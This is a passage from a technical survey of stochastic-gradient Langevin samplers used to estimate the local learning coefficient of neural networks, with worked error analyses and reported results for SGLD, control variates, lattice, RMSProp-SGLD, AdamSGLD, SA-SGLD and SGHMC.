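| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.9 | 25.0 | 81.9 |
| 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 75.1 | 25.1 | 100.2 |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 128.9 | 25.4 | 154.3 |

Tuning the step size until the estimate matches the known answer gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, but the estimate matches only because two errors cancel. The chain has 52% too much variance in the stiff directions, and the tether halves the contribution of the soft ones. Doubling the minibatch to 32 makes the gradients less noisy but moves the estimate away from the true value, to 88. The tuned setting also fails on a landscape with 300 soft directions instead of 100, where the true LLC is 200 and the estimate is about 150.

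A chain too short for the soft directions can hide the noise in the same way. The cancellation does not extend to susceptibilities or influence functions.

### What the general theory adds

Outside the Gaussian case, Vollmer and colleagues expanded the error of a long-run average in powers of the step size ε. Minibatch noise adds a first-order term that depends on the covariance of the gradient estimate. The discretization error is also first order in ε, so halving a small step size roughly halves both.

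Bounds on the sampling error can also depend on higher moments of the gradient noise, not just its variance. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, bounded the Wasserstein distance between the sampled distribution and the target, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that samples from one distribution must move to match the other. If the gradient errors have a finite fourth moment, the bound is proportional to the step size. If only their variance is finite, the bound is proportional to the square root of the step size, so reducing it tenfold requires a step size a hundred times smaller.

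Gradient errors with the same variance can distort the samples differently. Suppose the error is zero with probability 1 - p and otherwise ±σ/√p. Its variance is σ² for every p, but when p is small, all of that variance comes from rare, large spikes. For a Gaussian target, the chain's stationary variance is also the same for every p, but the shape of its stationary distribution changes. When spikes are rare, most samples have nearly the right spread and a few lie far away.

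An LLC estimate in a quadratic bowl depends only on the variance, so in the long run it is the same for spiked and ordinary noise. But a finite chain may contain no spike and give an estimate below the long-run value, while another chain with the same settings may contain one and give a much higher estimate. Like the convergence proofs discussed earlier, the theorem assumes a Lipschitz gradient and a target with a single, well-rounded peak, so it probably does not apply to most networks.

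### Whether small minibatches save computation

Smaller steps reduce the distortion that minibatches cause, but the sampler then needs more steps. Nagapetyan and colleagues concluded that minibatches therefore save hardly any computation. They found that each minibatch size requires a step size so small that the total computation needed to reach a target accuracy is about the same for all minibatch sizes.

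Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) withdrew this conclusion in *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. Two of them had worked on the earlier paper, and they now attribute its result to bounds that were not sharp enough. In the new analysis, full gradients require less computation only for small datasets, those with fewer than about 1,000 examples at a target error of 0.001.

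Their experiments on a one-parameter Gaussian model are consistent with this. With 100 examples and minibatches of 20, SGLD used about four times as many per-example gradients as the full-gradient method to estimate the average of sin(w). With ten million examples, it used about 17,000 times fewer.

The second comparison overstates how well SGLD samples the posterior. With ten million examples, the posterior in this model has a standard deviation of about 0.00004, so the allowed error of 0.001 is 26 times as large. That error may be acceptable for estimating an average of sin(w), but the LLC depends on the posterior's width.

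The one-direction formula can be used to calculate how many examples the chain must process to get the width right. If δ may be at most 0.1 in a direction with σ² = h, and m is well below nβ, the shortest relaxation time is 5nβ/m steps. The chain therefore processes 5nβ examples per relaxation time, regardless of m. With exact gradients, a 10% discretization error allows a relaxation time of five steps, which requires 5n examples. Minibatches therefore reduce the work by a factor of 1/β. At β = 1 there is no reduction, as Nagapetyan and colleagues said. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the work falls by a factor of 14.

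In this regime the choice of m depends mostly on hardware, because a large minibatch with large steps and a small one with small steps give the same accuracy after processing the same number of examples. Lowering nβ would directly reduce the computation required, but it would also change the target distribution.

### Correcting for the noise

Vollmer and colleagues proposed one remedy, a modified SGLD that injects less noise to compensate for the gradient noise. In one dimension, they multiply the injected noise by 1 - δ/2, which reduces its variance from ε to ε(1 - δ + δ²/4). Adding the gradient noise, εδ, gives a total of ε(1 + δ²/4). At δ = 0.05, the excess over ε falls from 5% to 0.06%. For δ above 4, the correction increases the excess, since δ²/4 is then larger than δ. In their tests with 1,000 examples, the modified method had less bias than plain SGLD at every step size when the minibatch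 size was 200. With minibatches of 10, plain SGLD was better at large step sizes.

In many dimensions, the correction requires the covariance matrix of the gradient estimate. For a network with 10 million weights, this matrix has 10¹⁴ entries and would take about 400 terabytes to store. Keeping only the diagonal requires one number per weight but ignores correlations in the gradient noise between weights.

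Control variates reduce the gradient noise at its source. The idea is to compute the exact gradient once at a reference point and use minibatches only for the change since then. With the checkpoint as the reference point, the estimate is

ĝ(w) = ∇L_n(w*) + (1/m) Σ [ ∇ℓ_i(w) - ∇ℓ_i(w*) ]

This estimate is correct on average, like the usual one. But an example with an unusually steep slope at w usually has a steep slope at w* too, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the variation between examples. In the one-direction case, only differences in curvature between examples still cause noise. If these differences are about as large as h, the noise variance near the optimum falls by a factor of roughly nβ, and δ drops below the discretization error.

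Brosse and colleagues proved that, for losses that curve upwards in every direction, this method needs about as many steps as the full-gradient method, and each step uses only a minibatch. They used the posterior's highest point as the reference, and finding it takes computation proportional to n. Nagapetyan and colleagues warn that their version of the method relies heavily on knowing this point exactly.

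Sampling around a checkpoint avoids part of the difficulty, because the checkpoint already provides the reference point and the formula does not require the gradient there to be zero. Computing the exact gradient at w* takes one pass over the data. For a million examples, that is as much computation as 2,000 steps with minibatches of 500, or 4% of a 50,000-step chain.

The second term in the brackets doubles the gradient computation per step, because the sampler has to recompute the checkpoint gradients for each minibatch. Storing them for every example would take about 40 terabytes with a million examples and 10 million weights. Plain SGLD could use the same computation to double the minibatch size, which halves δ. Control variates are therefore worthwhile only if they reduce the noise variance by more than half. If gradients vary equally across examples at w and w*, this requires a correlation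 above 0.75 between an example's gradients at the two points.

This condition holds close enough to the checkpoint, but a chain in millions of dimensions moves a long way in total even when each weight changes little. If the gradients at the two points were uncorrelated, their differences would have twice the variance of the original gradients. The method looks practical, since it requires at most about twice the computation per step. However, Brosse and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, and Nagapetyan and colleagues on logistic regression and a Gaussian model, so its benefit in a large network remains unproven.

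### The lattice random walk sampler

Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, changed the step itself. In their sampler, every weight moves by exactly √ε at each step, either up or down. The gradient only affects the odds. In the step-size convention used here, weight i moves up with probability

½ + (√ε/4) × (minibatch estimate of the slope of log p along weight i)

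The average move is then (ε/2) times the slope, as in SGLD. The squared move is always ε, regardless of the error in the gradient estimate.

For a single weight with a quadratic loss, this removes the distortion completely. The stationary variance s satisfies s = s - εks + ε, so s = 1/k, which has no noise or discretization term. Minibatch errors average out because they only change the odds, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them.

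With more than one weight, some of the noise remains. A minibatch that overestimates the slopes for two weights at once makes those weights more likely to move together. Mensch and colleagues prove that minibatch noise doesn't affect the diagonal of the step's covariance matrix but adds as much to the off-diagonal entries as it does in SGLD. How much removing the diagonal noise helps depends on the direction. If a stiff direction combines 100 weights equally and the gradient noise points along it, 99% of the noise variance comes from off-diagonal entries and stays in the samples.

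Their test on a linear regression with 20 weights and 1,000 examples is consistent with this partial improvement. They fitted a Gaussian to the samples and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact posterior and that Gaussian. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical, but perfect samples would have scored about 0.055 on this test.

| Minibatch size | SGLD | Lattice sampler |
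|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.9 | 6.1 |
| 32 | 2.44 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 (all examples) | 0.058 | 0.058 |

These figures are for the larger of two step sizes. At the smaller one, the lattice sampler was still better with minibatches of 64 or fewer, and SGLD was slightly better with 256 or 512. Mensch and colleagues estimate that their sampler needs about half the minibatch size for the same accuracy. Clipping the gradient term in SGLD usually made it less accurate in this test.

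When the estimated slope is larger than 2/√ε, the formula for the odds gives a probability above 1 or below 0. Mensch and colleagues cap the probability in such cases and acknowledge that this can introduce a bias. The cap matters most when the noise is already severe. At δ = 1, a gradient error of one standard deviation is enough to reach it. If the errors are Gaussian, the cap then weakens the average pull towards the checkpoint by about a third, and the variance along a single weight is about 1.5 times its correct value. With SGLD, it would be twice the correct value.

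The sampler also moves each weight by at most √ε per step, so its chains cannot explode as SGLD chains can when a network's gradients grow faster than linearly. But its only test with a language model kept the model's 350 million weights frozen and sampled a small two-layer classifier on top. That test measured prediction quality on film reviews, so it provides little evidence about local geometry or the LLC.

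### Noise in the loss readings

Even a perfect chain gives a wrong LLC if the loss readings are wrong, because the estimator multiplies every reading error by nβ.

Minibatch noise affects the LLC estimate most through the checkpoint's loss, L_n(w*). The estimator uses a single value of this loss throughout, so its error does not average out, while errors in the losses along the chain partly cancel. Suppose the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1. Measured on one minibatch of 16 examples, the checkpoint's loss has a standard error of 0.25, which shifts the LLC estimate by about 75 when nβ = 300. With a minibatch of 500 and nβ = 72,000, the typical shift is about 3,200. At the same nβ, 50,000 loss measurements along the chain, each on a fresh minibatch of 500, contribute an error of only about 14.

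Measuring the checkpoint's loss on a single minibatch can shift the LLC estimate in either direction, and a longer chain doesn't reduce this shift. If the minibatch contains difficult examples, the checkpoint's loss is overestimated and the LLC estimate can be negative even at a true minimum. The simplest remedy is to compute the checkpoint's loss on the whole dataset. Another is to measure the loss of the checkpoint and of each sample on the same examples, so that most of the variation between examples cancels, as it does with control variates.

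Replacing L_n(w*) with the lowest loss recorded along the chain usually makes the LLC estimate too high, because the lowest of many noisy readings is usually too low. Cai tested this on the bowl u² at nβ = 10,000, where the correct LLC is ½. Each recorded loss had a standard error of only 0.00025, but the minimum of tens of thousands of readings was about 0.001 too low, and the estimate came out at 11.0.

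Minibatch noise affects influence functions less, because the loss on a specific example can be computed exactly at every draw. If a susceptibility calculation takes both φ and L_n from the same minibatch, their errors are correlated and add a covariance that has nothing to do with the weights.

### Cai's repeated evaluations

The alternative LLC estimator, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss, does not use the checkpoint's loss, but random errors in the loss readings always add to that variance, so averaging over more draws does not remove their effect. In the bowl, these errors added 6.25 to the estimate, which was 6.83 instead of roughly ½.

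Cai's correction measures the added term and subtracts it. At each retained draw, one evaluates the loss on N separate minibatches. The weights are the same for all N readings, so any differences between them are evaluation noise. Let L̄ be the average of the N readings at a draw and v their sample variance. The estimator, which Cai calls SIVE (Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator), is

(nβ)² × [ variance of L̄ across draws - average of v/N over draws ]

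Cai proves that for any fixed path of the chain, the corrected estimate equals, on average, the value that noiseless readings would have given. This holds even if the noise is larger at some draws than at others and the chain has not converged. But the evaluation minibatches must be fresh, and the sampler must not also use them to compute its moves. Otherwise the path would depend on the random errors that the correction treats as independent of it.

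The corrected value can be negative by chance. Replacing negative values with zero creates an upward bias, which is large when N is small. On the cross-shaped loss u²v², where the target was about 0.42, the average with this replacement was 1.83 for N = 2 and 0.43 for N = 64.

Cai then applied the method to the five digit-classifying networks mentioned earlier, at every epoch (pass through the training data). Each reading is an average over 512 minibatches of 64 examples. The table gives averages over the five networks.

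| Epoch | Uncorrected variance estimate | Corrected estimate | Share due to evaluation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks and the corrected one rose, so even the direction of the uncorrected change was wrong. If each reading had used a single minibatch of 64, the noise term at epoch 40 would have been about 318,000, compared with a signal of 180.

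The 77.5% share is specific to this set-up. It rose to 88.2% when Cai halved the width of the tether and fell to 62.5% at four times the width. Each reading already used 32,768 evaluations, so for this dataset it would have been simpler to evaluate all 60,000 training images. That would have taken less than twice the computation and left no evaluation noise to correct. The method is more useful for datasets too large to evaluate in full at each draw.

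The meaning of the late rise is less certain. The slope of the loss at the checkpoint may account for part of it, because the rise remained in only two of the five networks when Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss along each path. Cai therefore treats the corrected number as a diagnostic for a given tether width and does not call it an LLC.

The correction changes the readings but not the chain. If gradient noise has pushed the weights too far out, SIVE accurately estimates the loss variance of a distribution that is too wide. The variance estimator is more sensitive to this excess width than the standard one. In a quadratic bowl, its estimate depends on the square of each direction's variance, so a chain whose variance is 20% too large inflates the estimate by 44%.

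Cai used gradient minibatches of 1,024 to limit this distortion. At the step size in these experiments, δ is still about 0.24 in a direction where the per-example gradient has variance 1, which would inflate that direction's contribution by about 55%. Larger gradient minibatches or smaller steps can reduce this inflation, but more evaluations per draw cannot.

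## Giving each weight its own step size: RMSProp-SGLD and other adaptive samplers

With a single step size, the stiffest direction limits how fast an SGLD chain can move. Suppose a model has two weights and loss ½(10u₁² + 0.001u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the stiff and soft directions from the earlier step-size table, again with nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1. At a step size of 10⁻⁶, the chain's position decorrelates in 20 steps along u₁ but takes 182,000 steps along u₂. The ratio of these two times equals the ratio of the stiffnesses, about 9,000, at any step size.

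The remedy is a preconditioner, which gives each weight its own step size. This is equivalent to changing the weights' units. If u₂ = 10x, running plain SGLD on x with step size ε is the same as running it on u₂ with step size 100ε in both the drift and the noise. Changing units doesn't alter the distribution, so the step sizes can differ between weights without changing the target, as long as they are fixed.

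*Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses the step sizes from RMSProp, a training algorithm that divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient size. If changing a weight barely changes the loss, its gradients are small, so it takes larger steps.

Gradient size is an imperfect stand-in for curvature. If minibatch noise dominates and the per-example slopes have variance σ² = h, a typical minibatch gradient has size √(h/m), so it grows only as the square root of the curvature. In the bowl above, the second weight has 10,000 times less curvature but gets steps only 100 times larger.

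| Choice of step sizes | Step, weight 1 | Step, weight 2 | Relaxation time, weight 1 | Relaxation time, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all (SGLD) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 20 steps | 182,000 steps |
| Divided by gradient size (RMSProp-SGLD) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 20 steps | 1,800 steps |
| Divided by stiffness (ideal) | 10⁻⁶ | 0.009 | 20 steps | 20 steps |

A hundredfold gain is still large, but it depends on the stiff and soft directions lining up with individual weights. If the loss is steep in u₁ + u₂ and flat in u₁ - u₂, both weights have gradients of the same size and get the same step, so the preconditioner doesn't help.

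### The update, line by line

Hitchcock and Hoogland give the version for a tethered posterior. At step t, the sampler does the following for every weight i:

1. Compute g_i, the gradient of the average loss on the current minibatch.
2. Update the running average of squared gradients: v_i ← b v_i + (1 - b) g_i²
3. Apply a start-up correction: v̂_i = v_i / (1 - b^t)
4. Set this weight's step size: ε_i = ε / (√v̂_i + a)
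5. Move the weight: w_i ← w_i - (ε_i/2) [ nβ g_i + γ(w_i - w*_i) ] + √ε_i η_i

The decay rate b determines how many recent steps the average covers, roughly 100 at Li and colleagues' default of 0.99. The small constant a prevents division by zero.

In the last line, ε_i multiplies the loss gradient and the tether, and its square root multiplies the noise. All three have to change together to keep the target the same. For small steps, the variance along a direction is 1/k times the ratio of the factor on the noise variance to the factor on the drift. If the sampler multiplied the drift of the second weight by 100 and left its noise unchanged, the variance would be 100 times too small, and the weight would contribute 0.0045 to the LLC estimate instead of 0.45. Scaling the loss gradient and the noise but not the tether would also change the target, because the tether on that weight would be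 100 times weaker relative to the loss gradient.

Dividing by the gradient size also limits how far a steep gradient can move a weight in one step. Since v_i is at least (1 - b)g_i², |g_i|/√v_i cannot exceed 10 when b = 0.99, so the loss term moves a weight by at most 5εnβ per step. Plain SGLD has no such limit, so its chains can diverge. An RMSProp-SGLD chain can still drift over many steps into regions where the loss overflows, because the limit applies only to individual steps.

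### The correction that a moving preconditioner needs

The change-of-units argument requires fixed step sizes, but RMSProp-SGLD changes its step sizes as the chain moves. If the step size is twice as large in one region as elsewhere, the chain crosses that region faster and spends about half as much time there, so the samples underrepresent it.

We can find the missing drift term by balancing flows, as in the derivation of SGLD. Let G(w) be the factor that multiplies the step size at position w. In one dimension, the drift produces a flow of ½G∂p, where ∂ is the derivative with respect to w. Brownian motion with variance G produces the flow -½∂(Gp), which equals -½G∂p - ½p∂G. The first part cancels the flow from the drift, but the second carries copies of the network towards places where steps are small. Adding ½∂G to the drift cancels this second part.

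With many weights, G is a matrix, and the missing drift for weight i is half of

Γ_i = Σ_j ∂G_ij / ∂w_j

RMSProp-SGLD has a diagonal G, so only one term is left, ∂G_i/∂w_i. It measures how the step size of a weight changes as that same weight moves. Differentiating 1/(√v_i + a), and leaving aside the start-up correction, gives

Γ_i = -(1 - b) g_i h_ii / ( √v_i (√v_i + a)² )

where h_ii is the second derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to weight i.

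Li and colleagues drop Γ to save computation. They note that it contains the factor 1 - b, which is the current gradient's weight in the running average and equals only 1% when b = 0.99. Under assumptions that include bounded first and second derivatives, they show that dropping Γ adds a term of order (1 - b)²/b³ to their bound on the mean squared error of a sample average. At b = 0.99, this term is about 0.0001 times an unknown constant. Hitchcock and Hoogland's update also omits Γ.

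### What Rensmeyer and Niggemann prove

*On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (Rensmeyer and Niggemann, 2024) showed that this reassurance is wrong. They keep b fixed, use exact gradients and let the step size go to zero. The chain then hardly moves over the steps that contribute most to the running average, so v_i approaches the squared gradient at the current position. G therefore depends fully on the current position, and the sampler needs the full correction. Differentiating only the newest term in the average gives a fraction 1 - b of that correction.

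In one dimension, they solve for the distribution that the sampler reaches in this limit:

π(w) ∝ p(w) G(w)^(-b)

If the sampler drops Γ, the exponent is -1. Since G is roughly one over the gradient size, the density is multiplied by about |g|. The gradient is zero at the peak of the target, so samples are sparse there when they should be densest.

The bias therefore remains even as the step size goes to zero and with full-batch gradients. Li and colleagues bounded the distance between the sampler's averages and those of its stationary distribution, but they assumed that this distribution was the posterior, as Rensmeyer and Niggemann point out. Taking b closer to 1 does not help in this limit, because the exponent only gets closer to -1.

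Rensmeyer and Niggemann checked the formula on a standard normal target with b = 0.9. They tested RMSProp-SGLD, two samplers that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2023 with the Monge and Shampoo preconditioners, and the original Adam SGLD, discussed below. They ran each for ten million steps of size 0.0001, and the histograms matched the predicted densities. The variances in the table follow from those densities.

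| Sampler | Predicted density, up to a constant | Height at the peak relative to target | Variance (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp-SGLD | \|x\|^0.9 exp(-x²/2) | about 0 | 1.9 |
| Shampoo, Γ dropped | \|x\| exp(-x²/2) | 0 | 2.0 |
| Monge, Γ dropped | (1 + x²) exp(-x²/2) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Original Adam SGLD | exp(-x²/2 - \|x\|) | 1.9 | 0.47 |

The closed formula holds only in one dimension. For many dimensions, Rensmeyer and Niggemann derive the limiting equation, with its correction shrunk by 1 - b, but they do not calculate how far the samples end up from the target.

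Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2025) also give a fix, which is to compute the shrunken correction and divide it by 1 - b. This restores the right distribution in the limit of small steps but requires second derivatives, which roughly doubles the time and memory per step. In the published version, they describe the fix as working for most of the algorithms they study. The exception is Adam SGLD, which is not a preconditioned sampler in this sense.

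### How much of the bias reaches a tethered posterior

In a quadratic bowl whose directions line up with the weights, each direction behaves like the one-dimensional example. With exact gradients, tiny steps and no correction, every variance would double, and so would the LLC estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland nevertheless found RMSProp-SGLD the most effective of five samplers on networks with a known LLC, so their chains must have been far from this limit.

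The length of the averaging window could be one reason. If the chain relaxes in far fewer than 100 steps, the running average covers many independent positions and stays nearly constant, so the preconditioner is effectively fixed and needs no correction. This would explain why Li and colleagues saw no problem in their own test, a Gaussian with variances 0.16 and 1. At their step size of 0.3, the chain relaxes in fewer than ten steps, and RMSProp-SGLD estimated the covariance matrix more accurately than SGLD. Rensmeyer and Niggemann's chain took about 20,000 steps to relax, and their window was ten steps.

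Smaller steps can therefore make RMSProp-SGLD less accurate. They reduce the discretization error, as in SGLD, but they also lengthen the relaxation time relative to the window, which brings the chain closer to the biased limit.

The soft directions of a real network take far longer than 100 steps to relax. Minibatch noise gives some protection in these directions. The running average contains the squared average slope, which depends on position, and the variance of the minibatch error, σ²/m, which may not depend on position. In a stiff enough direction with σ² = h, the squared slope is typically m/(nβ) times the error variance. With nβ = 72,000 and minibatches of 500, this ratio is 0.7%, and the variance along the direction is only about 0.7% too large. At nβ = 300, the setting that Wang and colleagues used for their 9-billion-parameter reward model, the ratio would be about 5% with minibatches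 of 16. Moving to full batches would remove this protection, although it improves SGLD in every other respect.

Near a degenerate minimum, the noise variance changes with position too, but Γ_i includes only the effect of a weight on its own step size. In a network with output a₁a₂x, the gradient for a₁ is the prediction error times a₂x, so its noise depends on a₂ and hardly on a₁. The same holds for each layer of a deep linear network. A step size that depends only on other weights needs no correction in the small-step limit, which may partly explain why RMSProp-SGLD does well on these networks.

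These arguments are weaker for a network that fits its training examples almost perfectly. Near such a checkpoint, the slopes for all examples are close to zero, so σ² can be much smaller than h and the average slope can dominate v. Nobody appears to have measured the bias in this case.

A simple precaution would be to stop updating v after burn-in, so that the step sizes are fixed and the sampler needs no correction. Rensmeyer and Niggemann discuss a related scheme by Wenzel and colleagues, who update the step sizes only once every few thousand steps, and object that it can hardly adapt to the local geometry. This objection matters less for a chain that stays near one checkpoint, because step sizes suited to the checkpoint may suit the whole region. They are less likely to suit the region around a point like the crossing of x²y², where the curvature along one weight depends strongly on the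 value of the other.

### The constant a

The constant a prevents division by zero and also controls how much preconditioning takes place. If a is much larger than the typical gradient of a single weight, then √v̂_i + a is close to a for every weight, and the sampler is effectively plain SGLD with step size ε/a.

In the two-weight bowl with minibatches of 100, typical gradients are 0.32 for the first weight and 0.0032 for the second. If ε is retuned for each a to keep the first weight's step size at 10⁻⁶, the second weight relaxes in 1,800 steps with a = 10⁻⁵, the default of Li and colleagues. It takes 7,300 steps with a = 0.01, about 45,000 with a = 0.1, and about 139,000 with a = 1, which is not much better than plain SGLD.

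In large networks, the gradient of each weight is typically small because the total is spread over so many weights. If the gradient of a network with 100 million weights has length 1, a typical entry is 0.0001. Setting a = 0.1 would then give typical weights step sizes within about 0.1% of each other, so results reported for RMSProp-SGLD could in effect come from plain SGLD.

If a is very small, the chain can diverge along weights whose loss gradient is exactly zero for long stretches, such as those that lead out of a unit that never activates. Their v̂_i decays towards zero, their step size rises to ε/a, and only the tether pulls them back. By the stability rule for SGLD, the chain diverges along such a weight if εγ/a is 4 or more. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 1, a must therefore be larger than 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the default of 10⁻⁵ is too small.

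The right value of a also depends on how the code scales the gradient. Li and colleagues compute v from the average gradient per example. *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2016) computes v from a gradient scaled up to the full dataset and sets a to 10⁻⁸. For a million examples, this equals 10⁻¹⁴ in Li and colleagues' units. Values of a and ε from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define v the same way.

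The minibatch size enters the step size as well. Where minibatch noise dominates and a is negligible, √v_i is about σ/√m, so ε_i = ε√m/σ. A minibatch four times as large doubles every step size, even though ε stays the same. The excess variance from gradient noise, δ, becomes

δ_i = ε(nβ)²σ_i / (4√m)

so quadrupling the minibatch only halves δ, whereas in SGLD it divides δ by four. On the other hand, δ now varies between weights in proportion to σ_i instead of σ_i², so the effective temperature is more even across the network.

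### Starting the running average at 1

Hitchcock and Hoogland start every v_i at 1 and then divide by 1 - b^t. This division normally corrects an average that starts at zero, which is too small in the early steps. When the average starts at 1, it inflates the starting value instead:

v̂_i = b^t / (1 - b^t) + (weighted average of the squared gradients so far)

With b = 0.99, the first term is 99 at the first step, 0.58 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000. A weight with a typical gradient of 0.001 has a squared gradient of 0.000001, so the starting value dominates for about 1,400 steps. If a is negligible, the step size grows from about ε/10 to nearly 1,000ε over that time.

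This causes a long warm-up in which all weights take almost the same tiny steps. The warm-up does no harm if burn-in covers it, and Hitchcock and Hoogland discarded the first 45,000 of 50,000 steps. But a chain of 1,000 steps with gradients this small would end before its step sizes had settled, so its samples would stay too close to the checkpoint and the LLC estimate would be too low. Increasing a shortens the warm-up, because the starting value stops mattering once its square root is well below a.

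Li and colleagues start v at zero and do not correct it, so their first step is up to ten times too large for an ordinary weight and is ε/a for a weight whose first gradient is zero. When a sampler starts at a carefully chosen checkpoint, a first step that is too small is safer than one that is too large.

### Two algorithms called AdamSGLD

Adam is a training algorithm that combines RMSProp's step sizes with a running average of the gradient itself. Two different samplers borrow its name.

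Kim, Song and Liang (2020), in *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts*, keep the ordinary SGLD step, with one step size for all weights, and add an Adam step to the drift. In the notation used here, with q_i for the running average of the gradient of -log p and v_i for that of its square, the drift is

-(ε/2) [ slope of -log p along weight i + c q_i / √(v_i + a) ]

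where c sets the strength of the addition. The noise stays at variance ε. The extra push is meant to carry the chain quickly out of flat regions and saddle points.

Kim and colleagues state a theorem that averages over the chain converge to posterior averages for any sufficiently small step size, with no restriction on c. Rensmeyer and Niggemann argue that this cannot be right because, for a large enough c, the noise becomes negligible and the algorithm reduces to Adam. In the limit of small steps, the extra drift always points toward higher probability and nothing balances it, so the samples concentrate around the peak. With c = 1 and a standard normal target, the samples have variance 0.47 instead of 1.

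In one of their tests, Kim and colleagues found that their sampler estimated the covariance matrix of a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation 0.9 as accurately as SGLD did. But they set c to only 0.1, which would lower the variance of a one-dimensional standard normal by about 8%. SGLD was also a poor baseline, because at their step size and noise level it produces a variance of 0.21 along the Gaussian's narrow direction, where the correct value is 0.1.

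Hitchcock and Hoogland cite this paper for the sampler they call AdamSGLD, but their algorithm is different. It is RMSProp-SGLD with q̂_i, a running average of the loss gradient with its own start-up correction, in place of g_i:

w_i ← w_i - (ε_i/2) [ nβ q̂_i + γ(w_i - w*_i) ] + √ε_i η_i

Here the per-weight step size applies to the drift, the tether and the noise, so the sharpening that Rensmeyer and Niggemann found in the original does not occur. Omitting Γ still introduces bias.

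Smoothing the gradient does not reduce minibatch noise in slow directions. It spreads each minibatch error over many later steps, with weights that add up to one, so the error's total effect on the chain is the same.

In stiff directions smoothing adds an error. With decay rate b₁ for the average, the pull towards the checkpoint lags behind the position by about b₁/(1 - b₁) steps, so the weight travels too far before it turns back. For a quadratic loss much stiffer than the tether and small steps, the variance is approximately

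(1/k) [ 1 + (ε_i k/2) × b₁/(1 - b₁) ]

An exact calculation shows that the variance is 48% too large when b₁ = 0.9, a typical value, and ε_i k = 0.1. Without smoothing, the excess at the same step size is 3%. Reducing the excess to 3% with smoothing would take steps about 15 times smaller.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested their AdamSGLD and RMSProp-SGLD on tethered posteriors of deep linear networks. Both worked over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. They also tried RMSProp-SGLD on single attention heads of a small language model. Their comparison did not include Kim and colleagues' algorithm, which shares a name with one of theirs.

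### Rescaling time for the whole chain

Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid the correction term by using one step size for all weights. Their sampler, SA-SGLD, keeps a running average of the gradient's squared length. It shortens the step when the average is large and lengthens it when the average is small, within fixed limits.

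The chain still passes too quickly through regions where it takes long steps. But since all weights share the same clock, there is a simple remedy, which is to weight each sample by the length of its step:

average of φ = Σ ε_t φ(w_t) / Σ ε_t

Unweighted samples have density proportional to p/G, so weighting each sample by G restores p. An LLC estimate would use the weighted average of the loss. This correction fails for RMSProp-SGLD because each network weight has its own step size, and a single factor per sample cannot correct for all of them.

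Rajpal and colleagues prove that the remaining bias is proportional to the step size, as it is for SGLD. Their proof assumes a Lipschitz gradient, so it does not cover linear networks with more than one layer.

SA-SGLD helps when the landscape is steep in some places and flat in others, because the chain can take smaller steps only where the landscape is steep. It doesn't solve the problem in the two-weight bowl, where one direction is steep and the other is flat at the same place. Both directions still get the same step size, so the flat direction remains 9,000 times slower.

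The published tests do not include a tethered posterior. On two-dimensional test landscapes, SA-SGLD entered narrow funnels that SGLD failed to explore. Rajpal and colleagues also sampled a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, letting the step size vary between half and twice a base value. With a Horseshoe prior, which pushes most weights towards zero and creates sharp funnels, SA-SGLD lowered the test loss from 0.086 to 0.080. With a Gaussian prior, it made almost no difference (0.193 against 0.192). The tether is also Gaussian, so any benefit near a checkpoint would have to come from variation in the steepness of the loss.

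## Momentum and friction: SGHMC and its relatives

A chain can also move faster if the weights have momentum, so that they keep going in roughly the same direction for many steps instead of wandering at random.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and minibatches

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Duane and colleagues introduced in 1987, treats the weights as the position of a moving object. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, compare this object to a hockey puck on frictionless ice of varying height. The height at w is U(w) = -log p(w), so the puck slows as it climbs towards improbable weights and speeds up as it slides back down. Its total energy, height plus kinetic energy, stays constant.

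The sampler gives the puck a random Gaussian velocity, lets it slide for a while, records its position and repeats with a new velocity. The recorded positions have density p. A computer has to simulate the slide in small steps, which changes the energy slightly, so HMC corrects for this error with an accept-or-reject test.

Using a minibatch estimate of the gradient is like adding gusts of wind. The gusts push the puck in random directions, but on average they increase its energy, and frictionless ice does nothing to remove it. Chen and colleagues proved that the entropy of the puck's distribution then keeps rising, so the distribution tends towards uniform whatever the target is.

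"Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo" simulates the dynamics without friction for U = ½u², using steps of 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 4. The noise adds 0.02 to the average energy at each step, so after the simulation's 15,000 steps the average would be about 300 instead of the correct value of 1. Redrawing the velocity every 50 steps limited this growth, but the samples still had the wrong distribution. An accept-or-reject test would correct the distribution, but each test needs the whole dataset, and the sampler would reject most long trajectories because the noise changes the energy so much.

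### The SGHMC update

Chen and colleagues' solution, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), adds friction to remove the energy that the noise puts in. For a tethered posterior, each step is

v ← (1 - α) v - η ĝ + √(2(α - ν)η) z

w ← w + v

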